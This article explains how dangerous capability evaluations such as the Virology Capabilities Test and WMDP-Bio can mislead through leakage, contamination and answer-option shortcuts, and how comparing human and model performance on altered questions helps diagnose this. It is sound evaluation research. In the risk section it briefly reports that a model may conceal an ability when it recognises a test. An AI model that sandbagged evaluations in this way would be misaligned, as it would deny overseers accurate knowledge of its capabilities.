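# Using human solvability checks to test what dangerous capability evaluations measure

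## What dangerous capability evaluations claim and how their scores can mislead

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help people do, something that could cause serious harm. Common subjects are biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. AI companies run these tests before they release a model and use the results to decide what safeguards it needs. The test yields only a score, typically the share of tasks the model got right. The claim that matters for policy is that someone who wants to do harm would get further with the model than without it. A high score can support that claim, but it can also come from leaked answers or from cues in the wording of the questions. One way to check for these problems is to alter the questions and compare how well models and people then do.

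The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), made by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, is a set of questions meant to be impossible to look up. The solver typically reads about a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong, looks at a photograph of the result, and has to pick the correct explanation from a list. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. Ho and Berg (2025) cite this figure in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* as a sign of how hard the test is.

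AI models now do far better. In September 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1 in the model's system card, the document in which a developer publishes test results. Anthropic counts any score at or above the expert average as notable. Based on this result and its other tests, the company concluded that the model "may cross" a threshold called CB-1, which it defines as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Models that cross this threshold get filters that block dangerous requests in real time, controls on who may bypass the filters, and security against theft of the model.

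### From a right answer to a claim about risk

Between the ticked box and that claim lie at least six inferences:

1. The model ticked the right box because it knew or worked out the answer, and not through luck, a leaked answer key or some oddity in how the options read.
2. A model that can pick the right explanation from a list could also have come up with it unaided.
3. Success on the test's questions carries over to the rest of virology, including problems that nobody has turned into a question.
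4. A model that can answer a question written by a virologist can also help a novice who does not know which details to mention.
5. The novice can act on the advice at the bench, and will notice when it is wrong.
6. The advice adds something that textbooks and a search engine would not have supplied, at a point where the attempt would otherwise have failed.

Comparing people and models on altered questions mainly helps explain why a model chose the right answer. It cannot show whether the model would help someone in the lab, and there is some reason to doubt that it would help a novice. When Anthropic asked its own science fellows to try designing a harmful agent with Mythos 5.1, the fellows found that they had to draw on their subject knowledge to phrase queries that got useful answers. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while those who did not, as a novice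 by definition would not, carried the errors forward. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose "harmful capability uplift" as the central measure, meaning the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. A test score with no comparison group cannot measure this increase.

Developers seldom explain these steps. An Alignment Forum post, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic publish results, often strong ones, and then call the model safe without explaining why such results indicate safety. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic's decision that a later model had not reached the next biology threshold, but asked what kind of higher number would have changed that decision.

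Anthropic does not base the CB-1 decision on one score. It had already placed earlier models in the category, and it concedes that it cannot say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 belongs there. Companies usually say they "treat" a model as belonging to such a category, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card likewise describes the company as "treating" its models as High capability in biological and chemical risk. Both companies are describing a precaution taken under uncertainty, which is easy to misread as a finding.

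### What a score measures

Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the skill its makers say it measures. An arithmetic exam written in difficult English has less of it than it seems to, because the exam also measures reading. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, traces the idea to a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. Kearns objects that AI researchers often treat a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with agreed answers) as if it were the ability itself, when people outside the field care whether a system can do mathematics, not how it scores on a particular mathematics benchmark. Some developers accept the point about their own tests. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists construct validity among the limitations of its biology evaluations.

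*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) uses the capital of Laos to illustrate how a question's format changes what it measures. Many people who can't name the capital unprompted will pick it correctly from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Some of them will never have heard of Vientiane, but will rule out the other three because they know where those cities are. The two questions give different evidence about a person's knowledge of geography, so a score on the multiple-choice version does not support a claim about how that person would do on the open one.

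Batalis, a biochemist by training, treats evaluations as experiments and uses an example from the laboratory. A researcher gives cells a drug and finds less of a certain protein in them. The drug may be suppressing production of the protein, or the cells may be breaking it down faster, and further experiments can separate the two explanations. The original measurement is sound, but it only shows that the amount fell. Batalis insists that an AI evaluation result can likewise be sound without supporting the broader claim people draw from it. Because the original score only records how many answers were right, an altered version of a test question serves as a further experiment that helps to explain the score.

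Her argument also applies to tests that look more practical than a quiz. Spotting errors that test-writers have inserted into a published laboratory protocol does not show that a model can help someone troubleshoot a failed experiment. Ho and Berg raise the same doubt about ProtocolQA, whose questions are built this way, and add that a real attacker could read the correct protocol, which is public.

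Several problems can make a score a poor measure of the intended skill. Leakage is any route by which the answer reaches the model without the model using that skill, such as opening a file in the test environment that contains the solution. Contamination is leakage through training data that contain the test's questions, answers or close copies of them. The standard case is a quiz that is posted online with its answer key and later collected in a developer's crawl of the web. A shortcut is a cue inside the task itself that gives the answer away, for example when the longest option is usually correct.

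Whether a model's earlier exposure to material counts as contamination depends on what skill the evaluator says the test measures. A model that learned virology from textbooks in its training data acquired the knowledge much as a student would, so its score on a knowledge test is fair. The same recall is a problem when the test is meant to measure reasoning about an unfamiliar failure and the model has already read about that exact case.

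Interpreting a score requires two reference points. One is chance level, the score expected from guessing, which is 25% on a question with four options and one right answer. Chance level is much lower when the solver must mark every true statement in a list and gets credit only for a perfect match. Five statements allow 32 possible answers, so guessing succeeds about 3% of the time. The VCT uses this format, so its expert average of 22.1% is better than guessing even though it is below 25%.

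The human baseline is the score that a defined group of people gets on the same tasks under stated conditions. For the VCT, the group is expert virologists, and the conditions include internet access and questions matched to each person's speciality. The score changes if the people or the conditions change. In one of its design tests, Anthropic gave models eight graded reports from earlier attempts as examples to learn from. It warned readers not to compare those results with the human scores because the human participants had no such help.

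### The main forms of test

Multiple-choice questions are cheap, a computer can mark them, and their scores are easy to compare across models and years. They are also the format most easily answered through shortcuts or elimination, because the right answer is listed among the options. Ho and Berg found in mid-2025 that automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

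Open-ended questions offer no answer options, so the solver has to produce an answer. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one example, OpenAI's Bio-Probe, in which the model reads the background to an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 results that seven academics had not yet made public, so the model could not simply recall a published result. Many open-ended questions have no such clear outcome to check answers against, so marking becomes another source of error.

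In agent tasks, the model gets tools, files and time, and has to produce a finished piece of work. In one that Anthropic ran with Dyno Therapeutics, the solver receives unpublished RNA sequences with a measured score for each. The solver then has to predict the scores of further sequences and design new ones that should score higher. Dyno had already given the task to 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology, who had two to three hours. In one of eight attempts, Mythos 5.1 predicted scores better than the best human participant. Tasks of this kind are closer to real work, but marking can reject good work or accept bad work. Anthropic plans to retire another design test, on evading the screening that DNA suppliers carry out, partly because its automatic marking may reject valid approaches and pass designs that would not yield a working virus.

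An uplift trial randomly assigns people to work with or without an AI system and compares their results. It tests the inferences about novices directly, which no test of the model alone can do. For instance, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) concludes from the transcripts of one laboratory trial that models frequently gave novices incorrect advice. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* estimates that developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, while a trial large enough to detect an effect costs millions. Researchers might manage such a trial once a year, but new models arrive every few weeks or months. For most releases, evaluators will have to rely on the cheaper tests, so it matters a good deal whether those tests' scores are sound.

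### Two errors and what they cost

Someone who takes an inflated score at face value may restrict a model for no reason. Even justified restrictions can block harmless requests. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with deliberately broad safeguards, and acknowledged in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. Two months later, the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that one Anthropic model's rate of answering benign biology prompts rose from about 37% to 57% in early November, which still left about four in ten unanswered. Nothing here suggests that the scores behind those safeguards were inflated, but if they had been, the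 safeguards would have inconvenienced researchers without improving safety.

An inflated score can also hide real progress. Suppose leaked answers lift a weak model to 90% on a test. Its successor, which has learned the skill, scores 92%. The evaluator records a two-point improvement, although the true gain was much larger.

The opposite error is to dismiss a score because there are signs of leakage. Leakage makes a score unreliable, but it does not show that the model lacks the skill, because training data that contained the test may also have contained the textbooks. If the information itself is dangerous, a model that has only memorised it can still repeat it to a novice. There is also some evidence that high virology scores do not depend on the cues in one set of questions. SecureBio built a second edition of the VCT, designed to resist shortcuts better. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release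 Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI's model scored about 61% on both editions, counting only the questions it did not refuse. If the model had relied mainly on shortcuts, its score should have been lower on the second edition, unless those questions were easier in some other way.

SecureBio holds that wrongly ruling out a biological danger does far more harm than wrongly suspecting one. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *L* the loss from leaving a dangerous model unguarded, and *C* the loss from guarding a harmless one. Guarding is the better policy when *p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*). If *L* is 99 times *C*, guarding is better whenever *p* is above 1%. Proof that leaked answers had inflated a score might lower *p* from 50% to 10%, but the safeguards should still stay on.

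Ho and Berg reasoned similarly about Claude Opus 4, the first model for which Anthropic activated its stricter protections. They did not think existing evaluations gave strong evidence that a model could enable an amateur to build a biological weapon, but they judged the decision largely justified because the evaluations could not rule out that possibility. They considered low scores more informative, because a model that does badly on these tests probably adds little risk. That holds only if the evaluators tried hard to elicit the model's best performance. SecureBio notes that scores usually understate what a determined user could extract, and that a model may conceal an ability when it recognises a test.

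Discrediting a score does not show that a model is harmless, which would take a test that can be passed only by using the skill in question. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, recommends confirming that performance does not collapse once evaluators control for shortcuts. A collapse is hard to interpret by itself, because altering the question may have removed the shortcut, made the question harder for anyone, or left it with no answer. Evaluators can help separate these possibilities by giving the altered question to people who have the skill but not the leaked information, and checking whether they get the same result as the model.

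## How comparing people and models on an altered task works

The comparison comes from research on reading comprehension tests, where a solver answers questions about a passage. By 2019 the best models matched people on some of these tests, and researchers had begun to suspect that solvers could answer many of the questions with very little reading. Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to find such questions in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*. They damaged each passage in a chosen way and checked whether a model still answered correctly. For a sample of questions, annotators then judged whether a person could still work out the answer. They called this last step "human solvability after the ablation", where an ablation is the removal of one part of something to see what depended on it.

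Their model was BERT-large, which Google released in 2018. Far stronger models have since replaced it and the models in the other early experiments of this kind, so the scores are out of date, but the reasoning still applies to any model.

### What a right answer on the altered version proves

The evaluator starts with a skill that the question is supposed to require, such as following word order, and chooses a change σ (sigma) that removes the features a solver needs to use that skill. For word order, σ shuffles all the words in the passage. Let *x* be the question with its passage, *y* the official answer and *f* the model. If the model answers both the original and the altered version correctly, so that *f*(*x*) = *y* and *f*(σ(*x*)) = *y*, the question did not require the skill, because the model reached the answer without the features that the skill depends on.

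Sugawara and colleagues paired 12 skills with 12 changes to the text and tested them on 10 public question sets. When they kept only the content words, dropping words such as "the" and "of", BERT retained 89.2% of its original score on average. It retained 78.5% when they shuffled the words within each sentence, and 95.4% when they shuffled the sentences. Their harshest change replaced every word with its part of speech and a number, turning a passage into a string like "@noun7 @noun8 @adv3". After training on this coded text, BERT still scored 61.2 on SQuAD v1.1, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, compared with 91.5 on the readable version. They concluded that most of the questions BERT could already answer did not necessarily require grammar or complex reasoning.

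The rule assumes that the model did not get lucky, so evaluators have to compare its success rate over many questions with chance level. Luck becomes more likely when they try many altered versions of one question. In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) found that for 98.7% of the items in one reasoning test, a model gave the right label for at least one shuffled word order, while people struggle with such sentences. The test has three labels, so ten random guesses would include the right one about 98% of the time.

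If a model answers the original correctly but gets the altered version wrong, the question may still be answerable without the skill. The failure shows only that this model needed the missing features, and another model might not. Even failures by many models cannot rule out a way around the skill, although one model's success on the altered version is enough to show that one exists.

In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built a question set to demonstrate the problem. They started from SNLI, in which the solver reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They added a code word to each sentence so that the two words together gave the answer. For example, A in the first sentence with B in the second meant "follows", A with F meant "contradicts", and A with D meant "neither".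 Either code word alone fitted all three labels equally well, so an evaluator who hid one sentence at a time would not discover the code, but a model given both sentences could use it to get every item right. In a more extreme version, the items contained only the pairs of code words. A model given one word of each pair could do no better than chance, so the evaluator would pass the set as sound.

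They found a milder version of this in the real SNLI. A model that saw only the second sentence scored 70.1%. Adding one word, the last noun of the first sentence, raised the score to 74.6% and solved 15% of the items that had looked hard. For example, when the added word was "camera", the model correctly answered that "The young boy is crying" contradicted the first sentence, apparently because children in the training examples smile at cameras. The same caution applies to virology questions with photographs. If the score falls to chance when the evaluator removes the photographs, that model can't get the answers from the text alone, but there may still be a cue that works only when the photograph and the text appear together.

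A right answer on the altered version of a dangerous capability question suggests that the question contains a shortcut, but does not show that the model relied on it to answer the original. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took items that a simple model could answer without using the context properly and rewrote the context so that the correct answer changed. A model that relied on the unchanged sentence would have kept giving the old answer. Across 600 rewritten items, a model given the full items usually switched to the new answer, which suggests that it mostly did not depend on the shortcut. Its accuracy was between 75% and 90% for seven of the eight kinds of rewrite, and 42% for the other.

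### The four possible results

The comparison pairs the model's answer with human solvability, meaning whether a competent person can find a sound reason for the answer in the material given. Sugawara and colleagues combined the two into four cases.

| Case | People | Model | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Solve it | Solves it | The question is easy and does not need what the change removed |
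| B | Solve it | Fails | The answer is still there, but the model was not finding it the way people do |
| C | Fail | Solves it | The model is using something that people cannot see in the material |
| D | Fail | Fails | The question may require the skill |

Case D is the only result a test-maker hopes for, and even that is weak evidence. A change that turns the passage into noise will defeat both people and models, even on questions with a shortcut, because it may also destroy the cue the shortcut relies on. Sugawara and colleagues took case B as a sign that the model had solved the original in an unintended way, but the model might just cope badly with damaged text.

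Case C points to leakage or shortcuts. If the altered material no longer determines the answer, a solver with no other information can only guess. A model that beats chance must therefore have used outside information, which may be leakage, or found a pattern in the material that people missed, which may be a shortcut. The model may also have legitimately used a true fact that the annotators didn't know, and the paper suggests using fictional passages to guard against this.

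Without a human check, it is hard to tell case C from case A. On SWAG, where the solver picks the most likely next event, BERT chose correctly 74.9% of the time without the opening sentence and 85.4% with it. Sugawara and colleagues reasonably suspected severe leakage, because the language model that wrote the answer options had trained on the same collection of books as BERT. But they did not test people on SWAG without the opening sentence, so they could not rule out that some of the right endings were obvious to anyone.

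### What the human check found

For the human check, Sugawara and colleagues took 20 questions from SQuAD and 20 from RACE, a multiple-choice set taken from English exams. BERT had answered all 40 correctly before they were altered. The table shows the percentage of questions that annotators judged solvable after each change, next to BERT's score.

| Change to the text | SQuAD, people | SQuAD, model | RACE, people | RACE, model |
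|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content words only | 100 | 86.7 | 95 | 90 |
| Words replaced with codes | 70 | 77.6 | 10 | 25 |
| Words shuffled within sentences | 70 | 70.5 | 75 | 85 |
| All words in the passage shuffled | 40 | 53.3 | 30 | 75 |

The widest gap is on RACE with all the words shuffled, where people could solve 6 of the 20 questions (30%) and BERT 15 (75%). At least nine of the 20 therefore belong to case C, even if BERT also solved all six that people could.

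One of the RACE passages is about Chris Ulmer, a young special education teacher in Florida. He starts class by calling up his students one at a time to tell them how much he admires them and give them a high-five. The writer is reminded of another teacher, who supports a child called Syona, and mentions that Ulmer has shared a video of his teaching. The question is what we can learn about Ulmer, and the options are:

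- He praises his students one by one.
- He is Syona's favourite teacher.
- He uses videos to teach.
- He asks his students to help each other.

With the passage intact, a reader can match the first option to the description of the class and reject the others. The shuffled passage has all the same words, including "Ulmer", "admiration", "individually" and "help", but the reader can't tell who did what to whom. BERT still chose the right option after the shuffle, even though a reader would have no good way to rule out that Ulmer teaches with videos.

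Sugawara and colleagues conjecture that BERT exploited biases in the options and in how they relate to the passage. For example, exam-writers may tend to paraphrase the passage in the right option and copy words from it into the wrong ones. "Praises" and "one by one" restate "admiration" and "individually", whereas "Syona", "video" and "help" come straight from the passage. BERT had trained on thousands of other RACE questions and could have learned this pattern from them. Even with the passage deleted, it scored 41% on RACE, well above the 25% expected from guessing.

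This check has weaknesses. It used only 20 questions, so each one is worth five percentage points, and the paper does not say how many annotators took part. More importantly, the annotators judged whether questions were solvable rather than taking the test themselves. An annotator who noticed that "admiration" goes with "praises" might have called the Ulmer question solvable, while a stricter one would not have.

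The two columns also treat guessing differently. BERT got credit for lucky guesses, while questions that annotators judged unsolvable counted as zero. If people had guessed on the 14 shuffled RACE questions they could not solve, they would have got three or four right, for a total of about 48%. That would narrow the gap to BERT's 75% from 45 points to about 27, which is still large. On the coded RACE passages, guessing explains BERT's whole lead over the annotators (25% to 10%), because 25% is exactly chance level.

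### When the solver can rebuild what is missing

In Case A, solvers may restore the feature that was removed. Someone who reads "Tesla used money fund experiments" will mentally add the missing "the" and "to" and then read the sentence as usual. A right answer would not show that the question can be answered without grammar, because the reader used the restored grammar. Sugawara and colleagues call this reconstructability. It undermines the method only if solvers can guess the removed feature and need it to answer the question.

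They therefore had annotators check both conditions on the same questions. The annotators could reconstruct almost nothing after shuffling or coding. When only function words were missing, they could guess them in 55% of the SQuAD questions and 15% of the RACE questions, but the answer did not depend on those words in any of these questions. No question met both conditions. The researchers admit that it is hard to judge whether an answer depends on the missing words, since annotators cannot easily ignore a word once they have filled it in.

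A model may also be able to rebuild text that people cannot. In *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023), Cao, Kojima and colleagues scrambled all the letters within each word of recent news sentences, so that one began "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs". GPT-4's restorations reduced the edit distance to the original sentences by 95%. Edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. When GPT-4 answered questions using the scrambled text as evidence, it kept 87.8% of the benefit it got from readable text. *Word Form Matters* (2025) found that language models recover the meaning of scrambled words gradually across their successive layers.

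The annotators' judgment that a text cannot be rebuilt therefore applies to people, but not necessarily to models. A model that restores the text and then applies the intended skill would fall into case C without any leakage or shortcut. This probably does not explain BERT's result on RACE, because restoring a whole passage from shuffled words is much harder than unscrambling the letters within words that are still in order. With a current model, an evaluator can investigate this possibility by asking the model to restore the original text before asking it the question.

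### Giving people the altered task

A year before the RACE experiment, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, had people sit the altered test themselves. They left the SQuAD passages alone and shortened the questions. At each step they estimated how much each word mattered, by how far the model's confidence in its answer would fall without that word:

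importance of word *i* = confidence with the full question − confidence without word *i*

Researchers repeatedly removed the word in a question that mattered least to the model's answer, for as long as the answer stayed the same. This reduced "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to the single word "did". The model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 78% to 91%.

The researchers then took 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly and recruited two groups of crowd workers, one for the original questions and one for the shortened ones. On SQuAD, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the official one, people's score fell from 80.6 to 31.7. On questions about photographs, it fell from 76.1% to 40.6%. The model's answers stayed the same because the procedure removed words only as long as the answer didn't change. The experiment's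 findings were how short the questions became, often one or two words, and how badly people did on them.

People's scores did not always fall much. On SNLI pairs where the right answer was "neither", they went from 55.4% to 52.7%. "Neither" is a natural choice when there is almost nothing to go on, so these people were probably right by default. So a human score that holds up after a change does not prove that the altered question can still be solved, particularly if one option amounts to "can't tell".

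Feng and colleagues thought the model was overconfident because it had never learned to be unsure about meaningless input. They did not blame leakage, or mainly shortcuts. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) makes the related point that an unchanged answer on part of the input may reflect how the model behaves on unfamiliar material, not what it normally relies on. When Feng and colleagues trained the model to be less certain about shortened questions, the procedure stopped sooner, leaving about five words on average instead of two. People then scored 51.6 on the shortened questions. The model's accuracy on ordinary SQuAD questions hardly changed.

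Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, disagreed with this diagnosis. They found that better-calibrated models shrank questions to the same sort of fragments, and that fragments made with one question set also worked for models trained on another. On average, the fragments closed 46.6% of the performance gap between randomly shortened questions and full ones. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the fragments may carry useful information that people cannot interpret. That may be right, but on SQuAD the most common fragment, at 40%, was an empty question, so in those cases the model picked the right phrase from the passage alone. People who write questions may tend to ask about the same kinds of phrase, and a shortcut based on that tendency would also work across question sets.

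### Shortcuts and leakage in the same test

In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to a test of common sense built from sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large." The solver decides whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase. Each sentence has a twin with one word changed so that the answer flips. Here, "large" becomes "small". They made two nonsensical versions of each sentence, one without the names of the two objects and one with only the part containing the pronoun ("because it is too large"). The model still had to choose between the trophy and the suitcase.

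RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, scored 60.7% without the names and 64.9% on the part-sentences. Guessing would score 50% on either version. When the model got credit only for answering both twins correctly, chance level fell to 25% and its scores fell to 40.4% and 33.9%. The researchers expected people to fail on these versions but did not test this with human participants.

That expectation is doubtful for some sentences. One item says that Sam broke both his ankles and is walking with crutches, but that "they" should be unnecessary in a month or so. Anyone who sees only the last part and has to choose between ankles and crutches will pick crutches. People can use this shortcut too, so it belongs in case A. In earlier research, annotators had marked this kind of giveaway in 37 of the test's 273 sentences. Without those 37, the model's paired score on the part-sentences was exactly 25%,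 the same as guessing. Its score without the names was still 34.4%, so the annotators had missed some cues.

The trophy sentence was not one of the 37, yet the model got both twins right in both nonsensical versions. Elazar and colleagues found the sentence on several websites that used it to explain the test. Two of those sites were in a web archive that reportedly formed part of RoBERTa's training data. The model had probably memorised the example, which would make it a case of leakage. Distinguishing this from the crutches problem required looking at individual sentences, because the overall scores could not have separated the two.

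### When experts know too much

Recent models produce the same pattern. Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, used 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle gives sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations, and the solver has to work out the rules and translate new sentences. The researchers deleted one example from each puzzle. Where possible, they chose the only example containing a word needed to answer a question. In the Pali puzzle, they removed the only sentence containing *hoti*, "is". They also made a second version of each puzzle by deleting an example at random.

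The researchers told GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash to answer "N/A" when the information was insufficient, but the models rarely did. On 21 of the 53 puzzles, Gemini scored at least as well after an example was deleted, even though it had judged, when shown the answer key, that the deletion made the puzzle unsolvable. On a Cherokee puzzle, its score rose from 70% to 90%. These figures are weaker evidence of memorisation than they seem, because most questions in a puzzle did not depend on the deleted example and the model attempted each version only once. The study also cannot distinguish memorised answers from clever inference, such as recognising part of a missing word in another example.

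Majmudar and Filatova judged whether the altered puzzles were solvable using a simple rule about which words appeared only once, with language models as a second check. Of the 46 puzzles the rule marked as damaged, the models classified between 23 and 33 as unsolvable. The researchers did not ask people, partly because experts in the 52 languages would have been difficult to find, but more fundamentally because a specialist who already knows Pali cannot easily tell whether an answer follows from the remaining examples or from their own knowledge of the language. A virologist has the same difficulty judging whether a question about a failed experiment still makes sense without its key detail, especially after seeing the original question.

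## Tasks with needed information removed or garbled

The simplest way to remove needed information from a multiple-choice question is to delete the question text and keep the options. In this "choices-only" test, the evaluator asks the model to pick an option and compares its accuracy over the whole set with chance, which is 25% for four options. A score clearly above chance suggests a shortcut or leakage.

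*From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (2019) reports that Aristo, a system for answering school science exams, scored 35% when given only the answer options, and 38% after training on options without questions. Its makers took these low scores as a sign that the answers were hard to guess. Models have since scored much higher without the questions on a well-known test of hazardous knowledge.

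### WMDP without the questions

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) is a public set of 4,157 four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. According to *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), the questions cost over $200,000 to write. Publishing truly dangerous questions would help attackers, so the writers asked about knowledge that leads up to hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. Li and colleagues thought a model with a low score probably lacked the knowledge to help with a weapon. They cautioned that a model with a high score was not necessarily unsafe, because it might be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps.

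Expert checking catches wrong answers, but it may miss options that give the right answer away. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) examined whether removing documents about dangerous biology from a model's training data would keep the model from learning about the subject. This required a test that a model could pass only with knowledge of the subject. The researchers therefore gave three existing models the answer options from the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP-Bio, without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.7%, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Llama 3.3's training data reportedly end in December 2023, and WMDP came out in March 2024, so contamination is unlikely to explain its score.

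All three models chose correctly on 405 questions, or 31.8% of the set. If they had been guessing independently, the probability that all three got a given question right would have been:

(1/4)³ = 1/64

Over 1,273 questions, that comes to about 20.

The models were not independent, however. They learned from much the same web text, two of them come from Meta, and they probably share biases such as favouring the more detailed option. If their successes were unrelated, multiplying their actual scores, instead of using 25% for each, gives about 179 questions that all three would get right. The real count is more than twice that, so they tended to succeed on the same questions.

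Some of this agreement could be luck. If the three models shared a habit unrelated to the right answer and always chose the same answer as each other, they would all be right on about 318 questions, a quarter of the total, even if the test contained no cues. But each model would then score about 25%, and each actually scored 50% or more. The individual scores are therefore good evidence that WMDP-Bio contains cues, but the list of 405 is only a rough guide to which questions have them.

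O'Brien and colleagues classed the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly from the options alone as shortcut questions, and kept the other 868 as a subset called WMDP-Bio Robust. Subtracting the 405 from each model's total shows that the models still answered about 34%, 29% and 27% of the remaining questions correctly from the options alone. Removing every question that all three got right automatically lowers their scores, so scores still above the 25% expected from guessing suggest that some cues remain.

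The researchers then gave the full questions to models they had trained themselves. They had trained one on unfiltered data and the others on data from which they had filtered out documents on dangerous biology, either strictly or more selectively.

| Training data | All questions | Shortcut questions | Robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Selective filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
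| Strict filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

The unfiltered model knew some biology, since it scored 43.2% on the robust questions. But it beat chance by 18 points on those questions, compared with 28 points on the full set.

Strictly filtering biology out of the training data lowered the model's score by 24 points on the shortcut questions and by less than nine on the robust ones, which suggests that the shortcut questions did require some biology. The drop may have been larger on the shortcut questions because they were easier and the model's score on them started higher. Another possible reason is that someone who knows the subject can answer many of them from the options alone. One asks what an enzyme does in influenza viruses. The right option is the longest of the four, but it also reads like a textbook summary of how these viruses replicate, so a virology student might well pick it without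 seeing the question. That student would still be using the knowledge that the test is meant to measure.

### The longest option

Test-takers can use other cues without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, which is higher than the scores of both their filtered models and comes within seven points of the unfiltered model's score. A likely cause is that question-writers add detail to make the right answer indisputable and put less effort into the wrong ones.

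To stop models from comparing options, the researchers made another version that pairs each question with one answer at a time and measures the probability the model assigns to that answer, adjusted for length. They dropped 197 questions that make no sense without the full list, such as those with "all of the above" as an option. On the remaining 1,076, the filtered models scored at about chance, so their nine- or ten-point lead over chance on the robust questions probably came from comparing options. But this format is also harder, so a model with only faint knowledge might fail it.

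The evidence for a length cue in WMDP's cybersecurity questions is much weaker. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, made a model forget facts from WMDP and then trained it on other facts from the same field to see whether its score would recover. The score recovered on only some questions, and they suspected that the model had become better at guessing. They asked Claude Opus 4.1 to look for patterns in the wording, and its answer was that the right options on those questions were often the most detailed.

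Sondej and Yang then compared the lengths of the answer options. The right answer was the longest option in 11 of the 21 questions where accuracy rose (52%) and in one of the other seven (14%). If length made no difference, a split at least this uneven in the same direction would still occur about 9% of the time. They had also kept only questions with answers under 60 characters, so these 28 questions may not be typical of the full set.

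### What people would score from the options alone

None of these audits gave people the options without the questions. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) involved people more closely than the others. It ran choices-only tests on 12 question sets with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did not count a question as having a shortcut if the models had inferred the missing question. Human annotators compared the models' guesses about the missing question with the real one, but did not try to answer from the options alone. Published human scores on choices-only tests are hard to find.

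Without human scores for comparison, the models' choices-only score of 50% to 55% on WMDP-Bio is difficult to interpret. Suppose people with no training in biology also scored about 50%, perhaps by choosing long options. Anyone could then use that cue, and it would inflate human baselines as well as model scores. If those people scored 25%, the models would be using something that people cannot see, which is case C in the scheme of Sugawara and colleagues. Testing virologists as well would show how much the options reward knowledge of the subject. If they did much better than the untrained group, a good choices-only score would partly reflect that knowledge.

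Such a study would cost little, because even a small group of people could show whether the true figure was nearer 25% or 50%. Someone guessing every answer on 200 four-option questions would usually score within about six points of 25%. A result above chance would not be surprising. As Balepur and colleagues note, education researchers have long known that students with partial knowledge find the answer by looking for patterns in the options.

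Those patterns may lie in one option or in the relationship between several. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) gives the example of a mathematics question with three odd options and one even one, where a solver may pick the even number because it stands out. The study found no strong evidence that the models it tested had memorised the test sets, and attributed their success without the questions to more complex strategies of this kind.

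Rewriting the wrong options can remove such cues, but it can create new faults. Balepur and colleagues examined MMLU-Pro, a revised version of a popular knowledge test for which a language model wrote extra wrong options. Scores fell as intended, but some of the new options were implausible and others were actually correct.

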